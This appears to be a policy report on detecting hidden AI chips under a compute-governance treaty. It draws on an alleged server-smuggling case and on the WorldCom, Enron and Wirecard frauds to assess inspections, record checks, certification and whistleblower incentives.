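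Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese server trader, obtained approval and declared that it would install 130 servers in Taiwan for its own use. It ordered them through Albatron Technology, a listed distributor of Super Micro's products, and this reportedly kept Super Micro from looking closely at Flying Tiger. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes a report that the nine include an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, and that prosecutors also allege the group helped forge documents to cover up the exports.

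The order was almost the same size as the 125-server purchase in the earlier example, and an outsider could have questioned it without seeing confidential records. Flying Tiger's business was selling servers, so its claim to need 130 of the most powerful ones for itself was odd. If each drew as much power as Nvidia's eight-chip B200 system, the order would have needed about two megawatts before cooling and other overheads. A buyer that meant to install the servers should have been able to name a building with that much spare power capacity, and the building's owner or the electricity company could have confirmed it.

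Suppliers have some reason to start asking such questions. In July, Chen reported in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (2026) that Nvidia was tightening its checks in response to the investigations. Super Micro said it was cooperating with the Taiwanese authorities, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026).

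### Why documents rate low and inspections rate high

Avellar and Grunewald give checks of export documents their lowest rating for effectiveness and on-site inspections their highest. They considered three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up mainly to resell to forbidden customers. A low rating means an adversary with moderate resources could defeat the method alone. A high rating means all three would find the method hard to evade. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results.

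Avellar and Grunewald give the low rating mainly because of forgery and hidden ownership, but even genuine documents are much less useful after the first sale. Under US rules, a manufacturer is generally not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless it has "knowledge" of the plan, although it must ask questions if it sees warning signs. To follow chips beyond the first foreign buyer, an auditor would need that buyer's records and perhaps a visit to its premises. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think that document checks are most useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers. Such a check would have found nothing wrong in the Super Micro case, because the sales were not direct.

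An on-site inspector can look at the chips and compare their serial numbers with a list, so a smuggler who wants to deceive her needs physical objects and people willing to lie in person. But the alleged deception at Company-1's warehouses was aimed at this kind of visit, and a non-working copy presumably costs a tiny fraction of the price of a real AI server. The high rating seems right only for an inspection that tests the machines. If inspectors only count boxes and read stickers, the visit deserves a rating closer to that of a document check, because the buyer controls the boxes and the stickers.

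Avellar and Grunewald draw similar lessons from the case. They recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives beforehand and verify them on arrival, check labels for tampering, and physically examine the equipment to confirm that it works. The strongest check would be to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the secret cryptographic key built into it, because copying a chip's sticker does not copy its key.

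The inspector would not have to test many servers. If a tenth of those in a warehouse were replicas, testing about 23 at random would give her a 90% chance of finding at least one, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. If they were all replicas, the first test would be enough. However, an eight-chip server can draw more than ten kilowatts, and an ordinary warehouse may have nowhere suitable to plug it in. She could instead open the servers, or have a few taken under her supervision to a data centre for testing.

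Inspections still depend on documents. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, an inspector can check that the right chips are present only if she has a record of which chips should be there. She should get that record from the manufacturer, because a smuggler who supplied both the record and the stickers could make them match.

### Evidence that the buyer does not control

Company-1 would have been a difficult case for the chip balance described earlier. If it had declared 8,800 servers under a treaty, its purchase orders, its asset register and Super Micro's sales records would all have supported the declaration, leaving no gap. The actual users in China would have declared nothing, and their purchases would not have appeared in Super Micro's records. Matching records do not prove that a company has the servers it declares, and external auditors learned a similar lesson from the forged bank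 confirmations at Wirecard, a German payments company.

The false leases show that a document's source can matter more than its content. Running 8,800 H100 servers would take nearly 100 megawatts. If Company-1 had instead spent all the money on B200 systems at $600,000 each, it would have had about 4,200 and needed about 65 megawatts. Very few buildings in Southeast Asia have that much power, and a utility or landlord could have told an auditor whether Company-1 was renting one. In May 2024, OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in what Bloomberg describes as a small data centre in Bangkok. If OBON is Company-1, its public plans were far too small for its orders.

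Power records would not have settled the matter, because the auditors were looking at equipment that was supposedly in storage, and a server in a box uses no electricity. Companies can have innocent reasons for storing equipment, as Microsoft did when it had chips but too few buildings with enough power. But storage is also very expensive, because $2.5 billion of servers with a five-year life would lose about $500 million of their accounting value each year whether anyone used them or not. An auditor could reasonably have asked why a little-known company kept buying servers when it had not installed the ones it had, and who was lending it the money.

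Trade data can show arrivals without the buyer's help. Bloomberg compared the indictment with commercial import records and found that OBON's imports in the category covering AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, climbed in April and May 2025, and slowed again before the August audit. This supports the prosecutors' timeline and the identification of OBON. But import records cannot show that the servers stayed in the country, and customs staff in the next country may see only a false description of the contents.

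An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so thousands of them make up hundreds of tonnes of cargo, however the boxes are labelled. A carrier's invoices and weight records could reveal large shipments leaving a warehouse whose contents supposedly had not moved. This would help only if the carrier was honest and auditors knew which carrier to ask.

The manufacturer's repair records are another source of evidence. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 70,000 chips in regular use would need about 300 replacements a year. A customer that claimed to be running that many and never asked for a spare part would look suspicious. Repair requests from an unexpected country would be even more revealing, if the people who had the servers were careless enough to make them.

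Avellar and Grunewald also rate location estimates and random return requests highly. The first method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers messages from servers at known places. It works only when the chip is running and connected to a network, so a buyer could avoid it by claiming that the chips were in storage. In a random return request, the government picks a few serial numbers and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This also works for stored chips, provided the staff who receive them can recognise a replica. Neither method is routinely used for export controls.

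Companies also sometimes disclose to one audience what they would hide from another. Bloomberg reports that the parent company of one Nvidia partner disclosed to the Chinese government that it had obtained Super Micro servers containing banned chips. The company evidently had less reason to hide the purchase from Chinese officials than from American ones. An inspector who compared a declaration with tax returns, loan applications or stock-exchange filings might find similar contradictions.

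Accounts staff at Company-1, the buyer, could have learned more than any of these outsiders. The charges do not describe Company-1's books, but the alleged scheme would have been hard to run without payments that made no sense for a company keeping its servers. Somebody had to buy thousands of replicas, rent warehouses to display them in and pay for the repacking. The customers in China presumably paid for the real servers, so brokers would have sent in more money than any small data centre could earn. Company-1's executives, who were allegedly part of the scheme, could have sent those payments through other companies. If they did not, a clerk who recorded the receipts could have seen that the servers had been sold, even though every document sent to Super Micro named Company-1 as the end user.

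## Corporate frauds exposed by accountants and internal auditors

Nobody has publicly credited a finance employee with exposing the Super Micro scheme, but finance employees noticed three older and larger frauds. Internal auditors at the telecommunications company WorldCom found billions of dollars of false assets in 2002. An accountant at the energy company Enron warned the chairman in August 2001, a few months before the company went bankrupt. Wirecard staff in Singapore reported forged contracts in 2018, two years before the company admitted that €1.9 billion was missing.

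### WorldCom's "prepaid capacity"

WorldCom carried telephone calls and internet traffic, partly over other companies' lines. The fees for those lines, called line costs, made up about half of its expenses. Accounting rules required the company to record them as a cost immediately, but from early 2001 its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, directed staff to record some of them as assets. This postponed the cost and turned losses into profits in three of the next five quarters.

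Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers joined WorldCom's board after the company's fraud came to light and reconstructed it for the board in *Report of Investigation* (2003). They found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and 2002, including about $3.5 billion of line costs recorded as assets. At $285,000 for a server with eight H100s, $3.5 billion would buy about 98,000 of the chips.

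WorldCom managers approved and tracked capital purchases with a document called an "authorization for expenditure". The false assets had no such document because nobody had bought anything. Senior managers told accountants at the Mississippi headquarters what to enter, under the label "prepaid capacity". The accountants were used to such instructions, and one manager often booked entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support.

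Property accountants in Texas kept the inventory of everything WorldCom owned, so they also had to invent items to match the new totals. In August 2001 the external auditor, Arthur Andersen, planned to test the account for unfinished projects, which held the first false assets. Six days after seeing the plan, the head of property accounting moved $544 million from that account into ten new fibre-optic cable assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Staff tagged them "SS Capacity", after Sullivan's initials. The following month they turned another $560 million into 12 assets and listed three of them as computer equipment.

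The second group, capital reporting, tracked what the company invested. It kept one version of its monthly report with the false entries and another without them. Staff in both groups became more reluctant as the entries continued.

| Quarter | Line costs turned into assets | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | $544 million | The manager who booked the entry had no concerns |
| Second, 2001 | $560 million | An analyst traced the assets back to line costs, and a capital reporting manager started looking for another job |
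| Third, 2001 | $743 million | Capital reporting expected the entry and got the amount on a Post-it note |
| Fourth, 2001 | $841 million | Property accountants would not book the entry, and the same capital reporting manager refused to work on it |
| First, 2002 | $818 million | Two directors refused to arrange the entry, and another accountant booked it two weeks later |

Several people at WorldCom refused to take part in the fraud, but none of them told anyone who could stop it. Beresford and colleagues found that many feared for their jobs, particularly in Mississippi, where the company was one of the largest and best-paying employers. One director went on making the adjustments because he thought that losing his job would endanger his immigration status.

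The property accountants told investigators that they had nowhere to complain. Their own managers were requesting or making the entries, and the internal auditors reported to Sullivan. Two employees took accounting complaints to human resources, but the company did nothing, and both left soon afterwards.

### The audit that missed it and the audit that found it

The internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, had already seen the false assets once without recognising them. During an audit of capital spending in late 2001, they received a chart showing that "Corporate" had spent $2.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, about a third of the company's capital spending. The group that ran the entire network had spent $2.9 billion.

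An audit manager emailed to ask what the corporate projects were. Investigators could not establish what answer he received, but someone soon cut the figure on the chart to $204 million. The figure in the final audit report was $174 million, which excluded line costs and some other items, according to a footnote.

The auditors did not pursue it because their audit was about how staff managed spending in the field, and the chart was only background. One employee told investigators that the team also did not want to seem to be digging in Sullivan's "backyard". An auditor checking a compute declaration could make the same mistake by accepting a footnote that excluded, for example, chips held for another group company.

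Cooper's team began looking at capital spending again in May 2002, a few weeks after WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, resigned. On May 29 the director of capital reporting told them that "prepaid capacity" explained part of a difference between two internal reports. They had apparently never heard the term. The controller, David Myers, emailed Cooper to suggest there was little worth auditing, and Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter.

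Cooper carried on. She told *CFO* magazine that her team worked at night and behind closed doors, and ran so many searches that the accounting system began to crash. According to Time's *Cynthia Cooper*, one auditor bought a CD burner and copied data in case someone destroyed it.

Anyone who could search the ledger could easily find the entries, because they were very large, round sums. Robert Pierson, a director on the operations side, found them independently within minutes of getting full access to the accounting system that spring. But few people had full access. In July 2001 Myers had told the employee in charge of the system's security to keep internal auditors out of the area containing headquarters adjustments. Managers also repeatedly refused to let Andersen search the ledger.

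On June 17 Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking for the documents behind the entries. An accountant who had booked one of them referred them to her superiors. Myers admitted that he had no supporting documents and said he would not create any. WorldCom disclosed the false assets on June 25, 27 days after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity and 14 months after the first entry.

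Cooper had advantages that an employee at another company might lack. Ebbers had left, a new external auditor had just replaced Andersen, and she had told a member of the board's audit committee about the entries early on. Even so, she told CFO magazine that the external audit partner was not concerned at first and that the committee gave Sullivan a weekend to write a defence.

### Enron's Raptors

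At Enron the false figures came from special purpose vehicles. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such a vehicle out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had put money equal to at least 3% of its assets at real risk. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), prepared for Enron's board, describes how the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that supplied the outside money for several vehicles, including four called the Raptors.

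Enron used the Raptors to avoid reporting losses on its investments. If an investment fell from $100 million to $60 million, a Raptor would owe Enron the $40 million difference, so Enron would report no loss. But Enron had funded the Raptors mainly with its own shares. A Raptor could pay only out of those shares, so Enron's shareholders would still bear the loss. If the shares fell too, the Raptor might not be able to pay. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors contributed $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax profit.

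Sherron Watkins, an accountant who had spent eight years at Andersen, discovered the problem in the summer of 2001 while reviewing assets that Enron might sell. She compared each asset's book value with its market value. An asset protected by a Raptor should have had a fixed value to Enron, but analyses from the business units showed that some of the losses were coming back to Enron.

Sherron Watkins testified under oath that the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and had essentially no other business (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of Enron*, 2002). She wanted to know who had lost that money. Colleagues explained the arrangement to her without apparent concern, and most seemed to assume that some accounting rule allowed it. She could see the problem without secret documents because her task took her across several business units and she knew enough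 accounting to recognise that a company cannot use its own shares to avoid reporting a loss.

### An investigation that excluded the accounting

Watkins did not confront Fastow or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, because she thought she would lose her job. After Skilling resigned suddenly in August 2001, she wrote anonymously to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and met him on August 22. Lay ordered an investigation but gave it to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the deals and that Watkins had urged him not to use.

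Enron and the law firm agreed that the lawyers would not question Andersen's accounting advice or review individual deals in detail. The lawyers interviewed Watkins, two Andersen partners and eight Enron officers, six of them very senior. On October 15 they reported that the facts did not justify a wider investigation. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge from deals with one of Fastow's partnerships, and by early December it was bankrupt.

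Powers and colleagues concluded that the investigation's scope had largely determined its result. They themselves found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the deals closely and consulting accountants, both of which Enron had ruled out for the earlier investigation. They also found that Watkins was right about several important problems, although she had some of the facts wrong.

Fastow learned by the end of August that Watkins had written the letter. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a human resources executive had said Fastow wanted to fire her and seize her computer. Enron moved her to another department at her request. Her warning seems to have changed very little. Enron closed the Raptors in September because they could not pay what they owed. She had not taken her concerns to a regulator.

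A treaty body that received a report of hidden chips could repeat Lay's mistake by only asking the company's managers whether their declaration was correct. It would itself have to examine the invoices and the asset register, even if the employee who reported the chips had misunderstood some details.

### Wirecard's missing bank statements

Wirecard, the German payments company, claimed to earn much of its profit through partner firms that processed card payments for it. It said trustees held large sums from this business in escrow accounts on its behalf.

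In 2018, Wirecard staff in Singapore told the company's lawyers there about forged and backdated contracts. Documents from the internal investigation reached the Financial Times, which began publishing the accusations on January 30, 2019. That October, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, which was not the company's regular auditor, to investigate these and other claims.

KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) on Wirecard lists records the investigators had not received for 2016 to 2018, including transaction data, the partners' contracts with merchants, and account statements and bank confirmations for the escrow accounts. According to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*, Wirecard handed over some documents months late and others not at all, and postponed interviews several times. KPMG also found that key parts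 of the Singapore business lacked an internal control system.

Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits* quotes KPMG's own conclusion that it could not adequately trace whether the transactions had existed. Both statements could be true, because KPMG had never received the bank records in which it might have found forgeries.

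A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) pointed out that the partners and trustees had given KPMG balance confirmations. A confirmation from a trustee is much weaker evidence than one from the bank, because a trustee who is lying about the money can also lie in the letter. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, had relied on such letters in earlier years. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said documents bearing their names were forged.

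Wirecard announced on June 22 that €1.9 billion was missing, according to the EU's securities regulator, ESMA. This was almost 17 months after the first newspaper article. Bloomberg Law's *German 'Siege Mentality' Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021) reports that executives admitted the money had probably never existed.

A parliamentary inquiry began that October and published its 4,500-page final report in June 2021, according to the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers heavily criticised EY for repeatedly approving the accounts, and one said the firm "could and should have noticed" the fraud. In a separate 675-page report, opposition parties blamed German authorities for missing early signs.

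Finance staff who could expose a fraud may instead be suspected of taking part in it. FinTech Futures' *KPMG's Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits* notes that Wirecard's head of international reporting was among six named suspects. A treaty body that asked a finance department to confirm a declaration might be asking people who had helped to falsify it.

### How a hidden cluster differs

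In all three cases the company's own accounts were false. WorldCom's property accountants became uneasy because they had to record assets that nobody had bought. A company with a hidden AI cluster, however, could have entirely accurate books. If an internal auditor like Cooper asked for the documents behind the cluster's purchase, she would receive them, and the bank would confirm the payment.

A less famous part of the Enron case is a closer match. In 1997 Enron wanted to keep an investment partnership called JEDI out of its accounts, so it needed a new independent partner. It used Chewco, a vehicle managed by one of Fastow's subordinates. Chewco financed its stake almost entirely with borrowed money, so it failed the 3% test. JEDI and its debts were real, but Enron had left them out of accounts that should have included them.

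When Enron and Andersen finally reviewed Chewco closely in 2001, they concluded that JEDI belonged in Enron's accounts. Adding JEDI and correcting for another Fastow partnership raised Enron's reported debt by between $561 million and $711 million for each year from 1997 to 2000. A company could try to hide chips in the same way, by declaring only those it owned directly and claiming not to control the vehicle that owned the rest.

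A hidden cluster should be easier to prove than any of these frauds once somebody suspects it. KPMG spent six months trying to establish whether Wirecard's transactions had happened. An employee who knew that certain chips were missing from a declaration might need only a goods receipt with serial numbers and an address to prove it, since inspectors could then visit the building. Giving her a reason to suspect anything is harder, because she would first have to know what the company had declared.

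Some people at WorldCom became suspicious when they compared the total capital spending in its public reports with figures they already knew. In the first quarter of 2001, WorldCom reported capital spending of $2.235 billion when it had spent $1.691 billion, an overstatement of 32%. Its chief operating officer, Ron Beaumont, whose organisation did most of the spending, noticed during 2001 that the published totals did not match his own figures.

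Pierson, who worked for Beaumont, noticed a larger gap in 2002. Sullivan was telling the network staff to keep the year's capital spending to $2.4 billion, while WorldCom had told stock analysts to expect about $5 billion. Sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment supplier, also complained that they were not getting their fair share of WorldCom's capital spending. Someone selling AI servers might complain in the same way if a declaration showed that a customer had far more chips than it had bought from her.

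Access to both figures was not enough on its own to expose the fraud. Beaumont asked Sullivan for an explanation and never got one he understood, but he let the matter drop because he trusted Sullivan.

### Letting staff see the declaration

A treaty could require companies to publish their declarations internally. A single company-wide total would help very few employees, because most know only about their own building or department. WorldCom's staff had the same difficulty, because when they questioned an adjustment, senior managers could tell them it was correct for the company as a whole. A manager hiding chips could say another subsidiary had declared them. To test that answer, an employee would need an entry listing the building, chip model and quantity.

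Companies would have good reasons to object to publishing such a list, because thieves, competitors and foreign intelligence services could learn from it where the chips were. A government would be even less willing to publish one for its classified sites.

A lookup service might reduce the risk. An employee would enter a serial number and learn only whether the chip or server was on the treaty register. An asset manager could check a sample from her building in minutes without seeing the company's total. The treaty body would have to run the service, because a dishonest company could make its own version confirm every number. The service would also need a complete set of serial numbers, but Scher and colleagues' draft calls for them only where available.

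Staff may not check a declaration even if it is posted on an internal website. WorldCom's capital reporting and property accounting groups discovered the false assets partly because their jobs required them to make their figures agree. Requiring someone to reconcile the declaration with the asset register would therefore probably work better than posting it.

Enron circulated drafts of its public disclosures to a large group, including accountants, lawyers, business staff and Andersen. But Powers and colleagues found that the company had no systematic way to identify every deal with Fastow's partnerships. The accountants who drafted the notes to the accounts listed the deals they knew about and relied on reviewers to add the rest. Because the deals were complicated, the reviewers generally deferred to Fastow's department.

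The staff preparing a compute declaration could defer to the AI division in the same way, because it would know the most about the chips. They should start from the asset register and the list of payments to suppliers, then ask the AI division to explain anything it wanted to leave out.

### A signature from the finance chief

A treaty could also make the chief financial officer sign the declaration and certify that the number of chips agrees with the company's purchase and asset records. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar requirement for US companies' financial reports. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving managers. Someone who wilfully signs a false certificate can face up to 20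 years in prison.

One objection is that Sullivan and Fastow were finance chiefs themselves. Fastow signed Enron's annual reports while running the partnerships that made them misleading. Cooper told CFO magazine that recent corporate scandals had typically involved collusion at the very top, which let the people responsible bypass most basic controls.

HealthSouth, a US hospital company, was an early test of the new law. Its finance chief signed a false certificate in August 2002, went to prosecutors the following March and pleaded guilty. A jury later acquitted the chief executive. The certification requirement did not prevent the false statement, but it may have given the finance chief a stronger reason to confess.

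The requirement would probably have more effect on junior staff. A finance chief who risks prison is likely to ask subordinates to confirm their own parts of the declaration in writing, and many US companies already do this for their accounts. An asset manager who had to sign a statement that the declaration covered every chip in her building would need to see the entry for that building and would have a personal reason to check it.

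Approval forms can become meaningless. Enron's approval sheets for deals with Fastow's partnerships came with the boxes already ticked. Some lacked signatures, and staff completed others after the deal had closed. One question asked whether any third party had told Enron that the deal was unfair, so an employee who had consulted nobody could truthfully answer no. A better form for chips would leave the count blank and require the employee to attach the serial numbers.

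Extra certification also takes up auditors' time. Cooper said that testing controls under section 404, another part of the 2002 law, had left many internal audit departments with less time for risk-based audits. Her team found WorldCom's false assets by starting a planned audit early. She also argued that internal auditors should report to the board's audit committee instead of the finance chief, who often sets the pay of the head of internal audit. That would be especially important if the finance chief had signed the compute declaration they were checking.

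The threat of prison works only if the government is willing to prosecute. If officials ordered a company to leave a cluster out of its declaration, the finance chief might risk more by refusing to sign than by signing.

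## How often finance staff report wrongdoing, and what law and contracts require of them

Insiders expose far more frauds than external auditors do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have handled. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit about 2%.

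Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11% and banks 3%. Multiplying these figures by the share of frauds exposed by tips suggests that employees' tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds and vendors' tips about 5%, which is more than external auditors exposed. A treaty body would therefore have good reason to listen to a server supplier's staff, who know what they sold and where they sent it.

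Account reconciliation exposed another 5% of frauds, after a median of 8 months, compared with 12 for tips and 18 for external audits. Reconciling a compute declaration with the asset register would be a similar check, but an employee who found a gap might still have to report it outside the company if her managers refused to correct it.

These figures probably overstate how often staff would report a false declaration. The ACFE counts only frauds in which someone misuses an employer's resources for personal gain, so the employer is the victim and usually wants to know. If a company hides chips, the employer is the offender, and if a government hides them, the offender also controls the police. When employees in the ACFE's cases told a person instead of using a hotline, they most often told their direct supervisor (32%). In a company with a hidden cluster, that supervisor might pass the report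 up to the people who ordered the concealment.

The ACFE category closest to falsified compute declarations is financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately falsifies the organisation's accounts. It made up only 6% of the cases and lasted a median of 24 months, twice as long as the typical fraud. Under the assumptions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 undeclared H100s could complete about 60 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

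### Who exposed large corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds in which the company itself was usually the offender. They started with shareholder lawsuits against US companies that had at least $750 million in assets, then removed suits that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it.

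In 64 cases the company's own managers or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees and outsiders exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
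| External auditors | 16 | 11% |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Customers and competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but still only 12% of all 216. The true share may be higher, because an employee could have secretly tipped off the journalist or analyst who got the credit. The researchers also credited only whoever started a scandal, so for Enron they chose the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal over Sherron Watkins, the accountant who had warned the chairman.

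Banks exposed none of the frauds, so lenders may be unlikely to report a hidden cluster. Short sellers and analysts together exposed 28% of the 152 cases, but they would probably be less useful for finding hidden chips. They look mainly for overvalued companies, and a company that hides chips from a treaty body could still report its profits to investors accurately.

In at least 8 of the 27 employee cases that Dyck and colleagues examined more closely, the person or group who exposed the fraud worked in finance or accounting. They included a corporate controller, an assistant treasurer and the finance chief of a division. At Cendant, a travel and property company, accounting staff exposed the fraud while integrating a newly acquired firm, work that would have given them reason to compare two sets of books. But none of the finance staff named in the study was a clerk or a buyer. Junior staff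 may see the relevant invoice without knowing enough about the rest of the business to recognise a fraud, or they may have more to fear from reporting one.

### Rewards, retaliation and legal risk

In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. More than a third of the 27 cases involved someone who stayed anonymous. An asset manager at a small data centre might be unable to stay anonymous, because only two or three people could have known which servers were missing from the declaration.

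Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the federal government can receive 15–30% of the money the government recovers. Healthcare employees are more likely to qualify for a reward because the government pays for much of American healthcare. They exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, while employees in other industries exposed 14% of the frauds there. The difference is statistically significant, although the 41% is only 7 of 17 cases.

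Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that rewards encouraged baseless accusations. They classed 37% of the original healthcare suits as frivolous, against 58% of those outside healthcare. Successful claimants received an average of $46.7 million, but that average comes from just three awards, two of them listed for the same executive.

A treaty could copy this system by paying people who report violations a share of any fine. If a government fined the invented company $1.25 billion, the price of its hidden chips, a 10% reward would be $125 million. A government hiding its own chips would not fine itself, so the treaty body would need its own money for rewards, and it might also have to help the employee leave the country.

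Legal risk was another likely motive. In 35% of the cases with a named employee, the person may have come forward to avoid liability for the fraud. This supports making asset managers certify their own part of a declaration, although someone who had already signed a false statement might be more reluctant to speak.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced protection for employees who report fraud, but the researchers found no evidence that it made employees more likely to expose it. Employees exposed 18% of the cases before the law and 13% afterwards. External auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, after a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The later period had only 38 cases, so this is weak evidence that imposing a duty works better than offering protection.

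Auditors also lost business for exposing fraud. Half of those who did so lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in other ways.

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) found in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* that cases involving employee whistleblowers were associated with larger penalties and longer prison sentences. This may be because employees gave investigators better evidence, or because they were more willing to report the worst frauds.

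### The frauds that nobody found

Studies of exposed frauds leave out the ones that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates their number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers searched them for other scandals. The paper compares how often frauds that began before this extra scrutiny came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

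Share of frauds normally detected ≤ rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at Andersen's former clients

For example, if fraud were found at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. The true share would be lower if the extra scrutiny also missed some frauds, as it probably did. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research on the quality of its audits supports.

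The economists estimated that 33% of frauds were detected (95% confidence interval 24–45%) and that about 10% of large listed US companies committed securities fraud in an average year.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate that employees publicly expose about 4% of large frauds. This assumes that a third of frauds come to light and that employees expose 12% of those. The studies define fraud somewhat differently, and their data end before the SEC began its current reward programme. Still, a treaty body would be unwise to assume that there is no hidden cluster just because no accountant has reported one.

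### What accountants and auditors must do

Qualified accountants have a professional duty to act when they suspect that their employer is breaking the law. Many national accountancy bodies use a code written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose *Responding to Non-compliance with Laws and Regulations* has been in effect since July 2017.

*Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, applies the standard to an invented company that illegally sells data from its AI recruitment tool. The finance chief should find out what happened, raise it with the chief executive, make sure the board knows and try to stop the sales. If the company does not respond properly, the finance chief may have to consider going to the authorities or resigning.

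A junior accounts clerk has a much lighter duty. She should try to understand the problem and tell her supervisor, or the next manager up if the supervisor is involved. She may go straight to an authority if a breach is imminent and would substantially harm investors, creditors or the public. That test might be met if she learned that her company was about to submit a false declaration, but it would be harder to call a breach imminent if she found a cluster that the company had left out two years earlier.

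Under the code, an accountant who reports a breach to an appropriate authority does not violate her duty of confidentiality to her employer. But a professional code cannot override a secrecy law, and it binds only members of the profession, which excludes most buyers and warehouse staff and many accounts clerks.

Nobody seems to know how often accountants use the standard. *ICAS responds to IESBA post implementation review survey on the NOCLAR provisions* (Buttery, 2026) describes a Scottish accountancy body's response to IESBA's 2026 review of the standard. The body, ICAS, had no figures on how many members had reported wrongdoing since the standard took effect. In its 2024 survey, 94% of members agreed that accountants should call out unethical behaviour, but this shows only what members think accountants should do. Buttery adds that some countries have not adopted the standard and that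 members working abroad have to understand local laws and protections.

Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an external auditor of a listed company who finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether it probably happened and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows. The auditor must report to the full board if the effect on the accounts is material, managers fail to act, and that failure is serious enough to change the audit opinion or make the auditor resign. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

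If a company hid a cluster but recorded the chips correctly, the only error in its accounts might be a failure to allow for a fine, and that error could be immaterial. Its auditors might then have to tell the audit committee but not the government. A treaty could close this gap by requiring auditors to report any false declaration involving more than a set number of chips.

UK money-laundering law requires banks and accountancy firms to report suspicions whatever the amount. Buttery notes that warning a suspected money launderer can itself be a crime. Auditors of compute declarations might need a similar rule against warnings, because asking managers about missing servers before reporting a suspicion could give them time to move the equipment.

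### Rewards for the people paid to look

The SEC pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, usually 10–30% of the money it collects. One of the programme's rules, eCFR's *Other definitions*, limits awards for several of the people most likely to find a false declaration. They include employees whose main duties are internal audit or compliance, staff of external audit firms, and company officers who learned of the problem from someone else or through the company's own procedures.

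The restricted groups do not include accounts clerks, buyers or asset managers, but Cynthia Cooper would have been restricted as WorldCom's head of internal audit. The restriction covers internal auditors because companies already pay them to find wrongdoing and might trust them less if they could profit by taking it straight to the government.

An internal auditor can still qualify in three situations: she reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, she reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, or she waits 120 days after telling her supervisor, the audit committee or the company's chief legal or compliance officer before reporting to the SEC. Accounting Today's *Auditors and accountants guide to SEC whistleblower awards* explains that the 120-day exception does not help external auditors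 who learned of the problem while auditing a listed company.

Few people had used these exceptions by December 2020. That month, the SEC announced an award of more than $300,000 to someone with audit duties, its fourth to a person with internal audit or compliance responsibilities.

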